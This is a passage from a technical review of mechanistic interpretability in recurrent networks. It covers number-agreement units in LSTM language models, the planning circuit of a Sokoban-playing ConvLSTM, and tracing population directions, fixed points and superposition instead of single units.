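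Removing the attractor's path raised accuracy from 74% to 94% for "the boy near the cars", which shows that the attractor causes errors. But this intervention fixed every unit's candidate at the attractor, in both layers. Fixing only the candidates of units 776 and 988, and then only those of the short-range units, would show which units transmit the attractor's effect.

### First-layer units that supply the number

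Lu and colleagues did not identify which first-layer units pass the subject's number to units 776 and 988. De Cao and colleagues found some likely ones by letting their search change the network only at the subject. These changes switched the verb's number in 88.8% of cases, using five units on average. Units 79, 93, 498 and 630 appeared in all ten runs listed, and two others appeared in some. All six are in the first layer.

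The two number units probably dropped out because De Cao and colleagues changed the units' outputs and not their cell states. Replacing unit 776's output at "boys" affects the other units for one step but leaves its own memory intact, so it can still pass on the correct number at the verb. Changing a first-layer unit's output, however, can alter what the second layer writes to memory. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units they found start the memory, while other units or cell states hold it.

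This agrees with the primary path, which runs from the first layer's output into the second layer's update candidate. But the experiment measured only the final verb. To test this path directly, someone would have to patch these first-layer units at the subject and check whether units 776 and 988 store a different grammatical number.

The number of first-layer units stayed about the same across training runs. De Cao and colleagues trained five more models from different starting weights, and the search again needed about five units at the subject and switched 88.7% of the verbs on average.

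### Italian models and nested clauses

The nested-dependencies study repeated the search for number units in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In all 20, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. With ten units removed, average accuracy fell to around 10%, so the models nearly always chose the singular verb. A singular default is therefore much clearer in Italian, where the plural verb form isn't also the verb's basic form.

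In 19 of the models, the most important unit's gates behaved as in English, opening at the subject and then protecting the stored value. Seven of these units encoded both singular and plural. In the Italian model released by Gulordava and colleagues, for example, unit 815 was positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. LSTMs can therefore learn separate units for singular and plural, but they do not always do so. The researchers also found a few units that stored grammatical gender until an adjective later in the sentence.

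They did not trace syntax units in Italian. They argue that similar units must control the gates because the models handle long sentences correctly, but correct answers don't show which units are responsible or whether one dominates, as unit 1150 seems to.

The study's strongest evidence comes from a prediction about sentences that the researchers had not used to find the number units. If very few units can carry a number over a long distance, the network should do poorly when it must store the grammatical number of two subjects at once. One such sentence is "The boy who the daughter near the woman loves knows the farmer", where "daughter" is the subject of "loves" and "boy" is the subject of "knows".

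As predicted, the model usually chose the wrong form of the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, because the number unit still stored the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when the researchers removed "near the woman", which put the inner verb next to its subject.

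That last result bears on the dispute about short distances. While unit 815 holds the outer subject's number, something else has to supply the inner subject's number. The researchers found ten short-range units in this model too, and these probably supply it, but the researchers did not test this by ablating them on the nested sentences.

The researchers asked 61 Italian speakers to spot verbs with the wrong number in similar sentences. Like the model, people made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. But in the hardest sentences, people stayed just above chance, while the model fell below it. Based on the LSTM's circuit, the researchers also expected the extra phrase before the inner verb to make the task harder for people, but any added difficulty wasn't significant. The circuit therefore only partly predicted human errors, although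 it predicted the LSTM's failures well.

### Agreement circuits in transformers

Recent work on agreement circuits, including *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), has moved to transformers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using four sentence types, two of which have a second noun between the subject and the verb. They ranked neurons with a gradient method and tested the top ones by ablation. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost completely.

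*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller circuit in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject. The head moves the subject's number from there to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons act on the verb's form. Because a transformer can attend to earlier words, this circuit doesn't need to hold the number in one place from word to word, as LSTM units 776 and 988 do.

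The ten subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. Yao and colleagues call them plural detectors. This resembles the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues describe, in which only the plural needs an active signal.

When Yao and colleagues replaced the activity of the whole circuit with its average, the model lost 78% of its preference for the correct verb. Patching in the circuit's activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete. Another attention head also carries information about number, and the circuit failed in sentences with an added adverb.

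Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training, which Lakretz and colleagues had listed as future work for their LSTM. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 94.8% at the end, but the circuit kept changing. Two attention heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number at first, and by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Half of the effect required 42 subject neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. A circuit map made from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another from the same training run, even if both choose the right verb about equally often.

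## The planning circuit in a Sokoban-playing recurrent network

The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units comes mostly from the size of its weights, but a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban offers better evidence about connections. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how the network's units pass a plan to one another, and in one case removed the connections to see what changed. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their work is probably the most detailed tracing of an LSTM-type network so far.

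### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network trained for 2 billion moves on 10 × 10 boards. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for each move. Training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance.

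Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, in 2019. It has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. A channel is one unit copied to every square of the board. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own cell state, gates and output. The recurrent weights connect each copy only to copies on its own square and the eight squares around it, so for each gate, the weights from one channel to another form a 3 × 3 grid, called a kernel.

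The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer sends its output to the next layer within the same tick and back to itself in the next tick. The third layer's output also returns to the first layer.

The network differs from a standard LSTM in two ways. The output gate uses $\tanh$ instead of $\sigma$, so it can be negative and reverse the sign of a unit's output. The layers also receive a summary of each channel over the whole board, which lets some signals cross the board without passing from square to square.

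Extra computation helps the network. When researchers ran it six extra times on the opening board before letting it move, it solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 76.6%. It also learned on its own to gain time by pacing in circles before it pushes a box, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

### Channels that store future moves

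Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What the channels represent | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The move the agent is about to make | 8 |
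| Objects | Mostly the positions of targets | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active at every square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. A whole route appears as a trail of active squares across the channels for different directions.

To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the current board and the moves the agent later made. For box-movement channels the average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.21 using the current board alone, so these channels carry information about the future. The labels for the combined channels are less well supported, because the correlation for those channels was 0.48, not far above the 0.40 for channels with no label.

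The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. A single channel per direction would cause problems when two boxes cross the same square. Suppose the agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The long-term down channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term down channel stores it.

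This handover depends mainly on one gate. Before the first push, the short-term right channel sends a large negative signal to the input gate of the short-term down channel, which keeps that gate nearly shut. The long-term down channel already acts on the short-term down channel's output gate, but this has little effect while the short-term channel stores almost nothing. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the right channel becomes inactive, the input gate opens, and the planned down move appears in the short-term down channel.

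Taufeeque and colleagues traced the handover by measuring how much each source channel adds to each gate and averaging over squares where a push to the right precedes a push down. Aligning the averages to the first push makes the order of events clear. A stronger test would silence the right channel a few moves early and check whether the down channel switches on too soon.

### How a path grows from both ends

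The kernels that process the image of the board start short pieces of path at the boxes and targets. Kernels between path channels then extend these pieces. Pushing a box right moves it one square, so a forward kernel copies box-right activity one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, where the box must have come from. Other kernels add turns by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. The weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so a path tends to run straight until it meets an obstacle or a target.

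Searching from both ends takes fewer updates. Suppose a box at square 1 needs five pushes to reach a target at square 6, and each update extends a path by one square. The forward path starts at square 1 and the backward path at square 5. They reach squares 2 and 4 after one update and meet at square 3 after two. Searching from the box alone would take four updates.

The network then converts the plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. The kernel from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel shifts the pattern up by one square, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. The next-action channels pick out the planned move at the agent's square and spread it over the whole board, where the final layers read it. After the move, signals from the new positions of the agent and boxes cancel the completed part of the plan.

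Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a transition model, since they encode where each push would put a box. But the neat pattern comes partly from averaging. The researchers also show the separate kernels between box-down channels, and note that many have the expected pattern but most do not. The average describes the kernels' combined effect, but individual connections may behave differently.

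The researchers tested the account on larger boards, after replacing the network's final layers with a small classifier because the original ones accept only a 10 × 10 board. Activity faded as paths grew longer, and the network failed zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the kernels that update the layers by 1.2 made the activity last longer, and the network then solved these levels up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop. The improvement with a factor of 1.2 supports the idea that weak extension limits the length of a plan. However, strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels, so other channels may also help to extend paths.

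### Pruning a dead end

The extension kernels also remove bad paths. In one 20 × 20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. At the wall, the output gate of a box-right channel became strongly negative, and so did the channel's output. The kernels carried this negative value back along the path towards the junction, just as they would have carried a positive one. The activity at the junction weakened, the other branch grew, and the two ends of the correct route met.

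When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network's planned route went straight through the wall. They then looked for similar cases in 512 other levels, choosing moments when a planned square lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square became negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They note that negative values in short-term channels have other causes, including competition between directions, and that they did not filter these cases out.

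### Choosing between two good paths

A box may have two equally good routes to a target, such as down then right, or right then down. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, while each one reinforces itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

It turns a slight lead into a decision. For example, suppose each direction's next value is 1.3 times its current value minus 0.5 times the other direction's, with negative results set to zero.

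| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0 |

Without the −0.5, both values would keep growing and neither direction would win. In the real network, on a level with two equally good routes, the slightly more active route normally suppressed the other within a few moves. When the experimenters set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which is direct evidence that these connections cause the suppression. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can store a later move without suppressing the next one.

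The network sometimes chooses the longer of two routes. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two half-built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first, even though its activity does not record the penalty for each move.

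This test bears on the claim in the 2025 title that the network has a value function, an internal estimate of how good each option is. Path activity helps decide which plan survives, but in this test it depended on which path connected more strongly, not on how many points the path would earn. The slides use only the phrase "sort of a value function", and the abstract of the 2026 version does not mention one.

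### Erasing only the carried-over state

None of this shows how much the network depends on plans from earlier moves, since it might make a new plan at every move. Setting the path channels to zero or to their averages would not show this either, because it would also erase whatever they had just computed from the current board.

Before each move, Taufeeque and colleagues instead ran the network on the previous board with an empty memory and copied the resulting values into the chosen channels. These values contain everything the network can compute from that board in one move, but nothing from earlier moves. This is a form of patching in which the two runs share the same board and differ only in their memory, so it removes the older plan and keeps the fresh computation.

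| Channels that lost their older state | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the 59 channels matter more than the 37 because there are more of them. Most of the useful memory is in the path channels. The 10.5% drop is well above the 1.9 margin of error, so the other channels store some of it too.

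In a second set of ablations, replacing every cell state with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and doing the same to the forget gates lowered it by only 2.7%. Replacing the outputs, the candidates, or any of the other gates left the network unable to solve any level. So most of the plan persists because the channels output it and write it back through the kernels at each tick. The number units in the language model instead hold a value in a cell state by keeping the forget gate open. Saturated forget gates that hide what controls them are therefore much less of a problem in the Sokoban network.

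### Channels compared with probes

Before anyone traced the channels, researchers found the plan with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, their probes used the cell states to predict which way the agent would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

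Bush and colleagues then plotted the decoded plans at each tick. The paths seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. They suggested that the network searches from both ends, and presented this as a qualitative reading of examples. The kernels add the missing mechanism by showing which weights could extend a path in each direction.

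To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to the cell states in 200 levels of each of two types, trying to make the agent take a longer route than usual. Depending on the layer, this changed the agent's route in 90–99% of attempts and a box's route in 56–81%. Adding random directions of similar size changed the agent's route in 28–34% of attempts and a box's route in 4–32%.

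A probe can also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a Sokoban-playing network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Later work traced the same network channel by channel, so the two approaches can be compared directly. On 10,000 moves, the researchers edited the network to indicate a different move and counted how often the agent made it.

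| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are for channels just before the final decision, so they provide little evidence about planning. For box movement, the channels beat the probe by 3.8 percentage points, but each score has a margin of error of over 2 points, so the two may be about equally good. The channels' advantage is clear for agent movement, but they still succeeded only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to including moments when the agent was pushing a box and these channels had no influence.

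The two accounts agree well and come from separately trained networks. They aren't fully independent, however, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both.

### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same parts in four more networks that differed in their random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves. Each network had short-term and long-term path channels, 28 to 36 labelled channels in total, and kernels that extend paths both ways. Most also showed the pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition. This evidence comes from predictions and weights, without the interventions used on the first network.

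Checkpoints of the first network show that the inhibition appeared early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training moves. The researchers measured it with

$$
\frac{s-k}{|s|+|k|},
$$

where $s$ is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and $k$ the average weight to other directions. This equals 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $k$ is negative, however small both are. The score of 1 at 19 million moves therefore means only that the signs were right. The weights continued to grow for the rest of training, but the pattern stayed the same, unlike the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, whose main attention head changed.

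### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. An appendix describes them as "not very useful", while the main text says their activity is sometimes important and seems to matter on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next move almost perfectly. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out another route. To test for one, they would need to hold the path channels fixed, change the unlabelled ones and see whether the move changes.

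Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. The agent may work on one box, switch to a second and return to the first to save walking, but nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change its plan for no apparent reason.

Later research has built mainly on the probes. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new Sokoban networks that run their layers only once per move. At first, probes recovered more of the agent's future route from a four-layer network than from a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. This fits the finding that plans keep developing in the carried-over state, although it doesn't identify the channels involved.

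Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could make such discoveries by themselves. They gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' findings. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings, as judged by another AI model whose scores agreed well with a human expert's. The agents were good at finding information with probes, but struggled with interventions and mechanisms, and did not discover that the network searches from both ends. Stephen Chung also co-wrote the original study.

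### Why shared weights make the tracing easier

In the Sokoban network, the kernels connecting a layer's previous outputs back to the same layer contain 36,864 weights (32 × 32 × 9 × 4). An ordinary LSTM layer with a separate unit for each channel at each of the 100 squares would have 3,200 units and about 41 million recurrent weights. Because the Sokoban network uses the same kernels at every square, someone who understands the kernel between two channels understands it for the whole board. Each board also provides many examples of the same connection, which makes averages more reliable.

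Sokoban also makes the circuit easier to trace. A planned push has a direction and a location, so a researcher can guess what a channel represents and check the guess against the agent's later moves. The rules are local, since a push moves a box by one square, and a 3 × 3 kernel is just large enough to represent that.

A language model lacks these advantages. Unit 776 has no copies elsewhere in its layer, and we can learn nothing about other pairs of units from how unit 1150 affects it. Sentences also have no fixed grid on which to plot a unit's values. The Sokoban network is also small, with 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. Even with all these advantages, the account of it is still partial.

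## When single units are the wrong parts to trace

A map of single units can fail because a network may store one variable across many units. Suppose a network without gates holds the value 1 as an activity of 0.1 in each of 100 units. Multiplying each activity by 0.1 and adding the results recovers the value. These units can pass nine tenths of the value to another 100 units at the next step through 10,000 connections, each with a weight of only 0.009. Silencing one source unit lowers the transmitted value from 0.9 to 0.891.

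This network does something very simple, but a unit map of it shows 10,000 weak links, or none after thresholding. It is better to trace a direction, the fixed weighted combination of units that holds the value. Something similar may explain why the densely connected units in the AlgZoo network were so hard to read one at a time. Hu and colleagues also cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.

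### Two units that interact and two variables that don't

Take two units with no gates:

$$
a_t = 0.5\,a_{t-1} + 0.4\,b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = 0.4\,a_{t-1} + 0.5\,b_{t-1}
$$

Each unit influences the other almost as strongly as it influences itself, whether one reads the weights, takes derivatives or silences a unit. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same state with two new variables:

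$$
u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}
$$

Substituting these into the update gives

$$
u_t = 0.9\,u_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = 0.1\,v_{t-1}.
$$

The network is the same, but the new variables do not influence each other. After five steps, $u$ retains 59% of its value and $v$ retains almost none. Over those five steps, 16 paths lead from A to B, but only one leads from $u$ back to itself.

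The choice of axes also affects how one interprets an ablation. Suppose both units start at 1 and we set A to zero.

| Steps after the change | Either unit, undisturbed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

When the units are traced individually, B seems to restore A's lost value while losing some of its own. In the rotated axes, the ablation halved $u$, which then decayed at its usual rate, and introduced a $v$ component that quickly disappeared, so neither unit was compensating for the other.

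Variables like $u$ and $v$ are called modes, which are independent patterns of activity in a linear system. In some networks, two variables keep turning into each other, so they have to be treated as a pair. Modes also need not be at right angles. A nonlinear network has modes only as an approximation near a particular state.

### Fixed points and movement between them

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to choose those states. They looked for fixed points, where the network would stay if its input did not change, and for slow points, where it would barely move. Near such a state the update is approximately linear, so the Jacobian there gives the modes. For a network of $N$ units whose update with no input is $F$, one can find fixed points by minimizing

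$$
q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h)\rVert^2
$$

from many starting states that the network visits during its task. At a fixed point, $q$ is zero.

Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and its own output, which had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles, where the state returns after a small push in any direction except one. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle until it switched to another memory. They could therefore explain the network's memory using eight stable states and the routes between them, without tracing up to a million connections.

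*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. The paper describes the activity of individual units as inscrutable at a glance, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the whole layer. About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve, called a line attractor. The state's position along this curve acts as a running total of the evidence. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words like "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words left it roughly in place.

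In the linear approximation, the lasting effect of a word $x$ after $k$ more words is

$$
\lambda^k \,\big(\ell^{\top} J_{\text{in}}\,x\big)\, r .
$$

$J_{\text{in}}\,x$ is the word's immediate effect on the layer. The vector $\ell$ measures how much of that effect enters the slowest mode, $r$ is the direction in which it persists, and $\lambda$ is the fraction that remains from one word to the next. On Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while an average review had about 175 words.

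Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in plain recurrent networks and two other gated designs, across three sets of reviews. Researchers still use the approach. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how it extends to $N$ classes, where the resting states form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

Sentiment suits a one-direction account because a running total ignores word order, which matters little for this task. A word-counting classifier scored 93.37% on the Yelp reviews, against 95.05% for the LSTM, and it beat the LSTM on IMDB film reviews. The line attractor also doesn't explain how a network handles phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied these effects in a gated recurrent unit network trained on an artificial task. It again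 found a line attractor, plus faster modes linked to "not" and "extremely".

The linear approximation has limits too. The approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated from word to word, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. The fixed points therefore describe what the network does only in outline.

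### Items of different ages in the same units

Memory gives a network another reason to spread information over its units. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, trained small networks to repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps. At any moment such a network has to hold $k+1$ inputs of different ages. If the update is linear, with recurrent weights $W$ and input weights $w$, the state is

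$$
h_t = \sum_{s\ge 0} W^s w\,x_{t-s}.
$$

An input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $W^s w$, so its direction changes as it gets older. Temporal superposition occurs when the network has to hold more of these directions than it has units.

Suppose the input enters unit 1 of a two-unit network, and the recurrent weights rotate the state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 0.9 of its size at each step. The units then hold

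$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= x_t - 0.81\,x_{t-2} + \dots\\
\text{unit 2} &= 0.9\,x_{t-1} - 0.729\,x_{t-3} + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

A unit map would correctly show two strong connections between these units, one positive and one negative. But each unit holds more than one input, and silencing unit 1 erases every other input at once. The inputs also interfere with one another. If $x_t$ and $x_{t-2}$ are both 1, unit 1 is near 0.19 (ignoring older inputs), which looks like a single weak input.

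Sharma and colleagues found that trained networks reduce this interference through where they store the waiting inputs. A ReLU on the output turns negative values into zero, so an input stored in a direction that contributes negatively cannot disturb the answer. When inputs were rare, networks with a ReLU in both the update and the output moved the waiting inputs into such directions, then moved each one out when it was needed. These networks could also erase an old input immediately, whereas a linear network can only let it fade.

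A longer delay also reduces how many kinds of input a network can keep. Two-unit networks with ReLU, given five kinds of input of unequal importance, kept all five when there was no delay. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that they kept three with a one-step delay, two with a two-step delay, and one with a delay of three or more steps. A network either held a kind of input for the whole delay or dropped it. Sharma and colleagues saw the same strategy for arranging inputs in networks of 100 units with 75 kinds of input and a two-step delay, or 225 combinations of kind and age.

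These networks had no gates, and their only task was to repeat independent inputs after a fixed delay. Sharma and colleagues note that networks trained with random delays tend to hold their activity steady instead, which agrees with what Hintze and colleagues found in their plain networks. An LSTM's cell state also stays in place when its forget gate is near 1, so an item needn't move to a new direction over time.

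### Why gates and thresholds favour single units

Gates give the axes of single units a special status. Suppose two cell states have forget gates of 0.9 and 0.5 and write nothing new. Neither affects the other. If we apply the same 45-degree rotation as before, however, the new variables do interact:

$$
u_t = 0.7\,u_{t-1} - 0.2\,v_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = -0.2\,u_{t-1} + 0.7\,v_{t-1}
$$

Unlike in the earlier example, the rotation here creates connections instead of removing them. The interaction disappears only when the two gates are equal. Therefore, if a network has to keep two variables for different lengths of time, the simplest arrangement is to store them in separate units. A plain recurrent network has no gates to impose this arrangement, though its squashing function also acts on each unit separately.

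Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested how much of an LSTM's ability comes from its gates. Expanding the cell-state update, and starting from an empty memory, gives

$$
c_{i,t} = \sum_{s\le t}\Big(n_{i,s}\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_{i,r}\Big)\,g_{i,s},
$$

so each cell state is a weighted sum of its own past candidates, with weights that its own gates set. Levy and colleagues removed the recurrent connections into the candidate, leaving it dependent only on the current input. This version performed as well as a full LSTM in most settings.

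That supports tracing what a single cell state stores, but the signals that control its gates can come from many units. Gates also don't guarantee that each variable gets its own unit, since the sentiment LSTMs had gates and their activity still lay mostly along a few directions. The two number units in the language model show only that an LSTM can learn to store information in a single unit.

Thresholds can also favour single units, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. These networks imitate a process with several hidden states, but without input every starting state led to the same fixed point, so fixed points explain little about them. With random input, the state kept circling. It stayed in slow regions for more than eight steps on average, then crossed to the next almost deterministically.

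Six "kick neurons" out of 150 units, three for each direction, triggered the crossings. In the slow regions their total input is far below zero, so ReLU keeps them silent. Near the edge of a region their total input approaches zero, and a little random input can switch them on. The ablations described earlier confirmed their role, and doubling their activity made the state overshoot the next region. What starts each crossing can therefore be described with these six units, although describing the circling requires the whole population.

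Evidence from transformers also supports tracing single units. Many researchers prefer sparse autoencoder features to neurons because they expect single neurons to mix several meanings. These features are directions that a separate network learns so that a few of them add up to approximately the original activity. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with these features. Once they used a better gradient method, neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement were about as small and accurate as feature circuits.

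Circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons' values right after the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, than when built from the feed-forward layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. For most of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This makes single units a reasonable starting point for LSTMs too, but the comparison isn't exact because a transformer's feed-forward neurons don't have to hold anything from one word to the next. The need for memory led the networks of Sharma and colleagues to share units. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

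### Tracing from one direction to another

Gradients and ablations work on directions almost as they do on units. A researcher needs two vectors for each variable. The reading vector $\ell$ gives the variable's value, $\ell\cdot h$, and the writing vector $r$ gives the change in each unit when the variable rises by 1, so $\ell\cdot r = 1$. For axes at right angles, the two can be the same vector of length one. If $J$ is the Jacobian product over the chosen lag, the influence of variable $p$ on variable $q$ is

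$$
\ell_q^{\top} J\, r_p .
$$

For single units, each vector has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, which gives the ordinary Jacobian entry. For other variables, the backward pass starts from $\ell_q$ instead of a single 1 and takes no more computation. Ablating a variable means replacing $h$ with $h - (\ell\cdot h)\,r$, and patching it from another run with state $h'$ means adding $(\ell\cdot h' - \ell\cdot h)\,r$ to $h$. In an LSTM, one can make these changes in the cell states and then recompute the outputs.

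The harder problem is choosing the directions. A 650-unit layer has infinitely many. The directions along which activity varies most may have little effect on the target, and a probe can pick out information that the network never uses. Sparse autoencoders supply a list of directions, called features, but Hu and colleagues point out that the list isn't unique and that individual features can differ between training runs. The features also leave part of the activity unexplained, and any influence through that part is missing from the map. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) builds its directions from the variables that the network has to store, which requires knowing what those variables are.

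Direct effects also become harder to define. Raising unit A while holding B fixed changes both $u$ and $v$, and raising $u$ while holding $v$ fixed changes both A and B. So to hold "everything else" fixed, a researcher must choose a complete set of axes, including ones with no known meaning.

The right direction to trace can also change as the network runs. The Jacobians in the sentiment networks differed between fixed points. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes networks that store a sequence on a curved surface whose shape changes when they retrieve it. In such a network, a direction chosen while the network stores an item may not be the right one to trace when it retrieves that item.

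Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between units and larger structures as a hypothesis to test. In the number-agreement circuit, one could silence unit 1150 and record the gates of the two number units, then restore it and record them again after removing the direction for syntactic depth from all the other units. Unit 1150 would be the right part to trace if only the first change disturbed the gates, while a disturbance from only the second would mean that the controller is spread across the layer.
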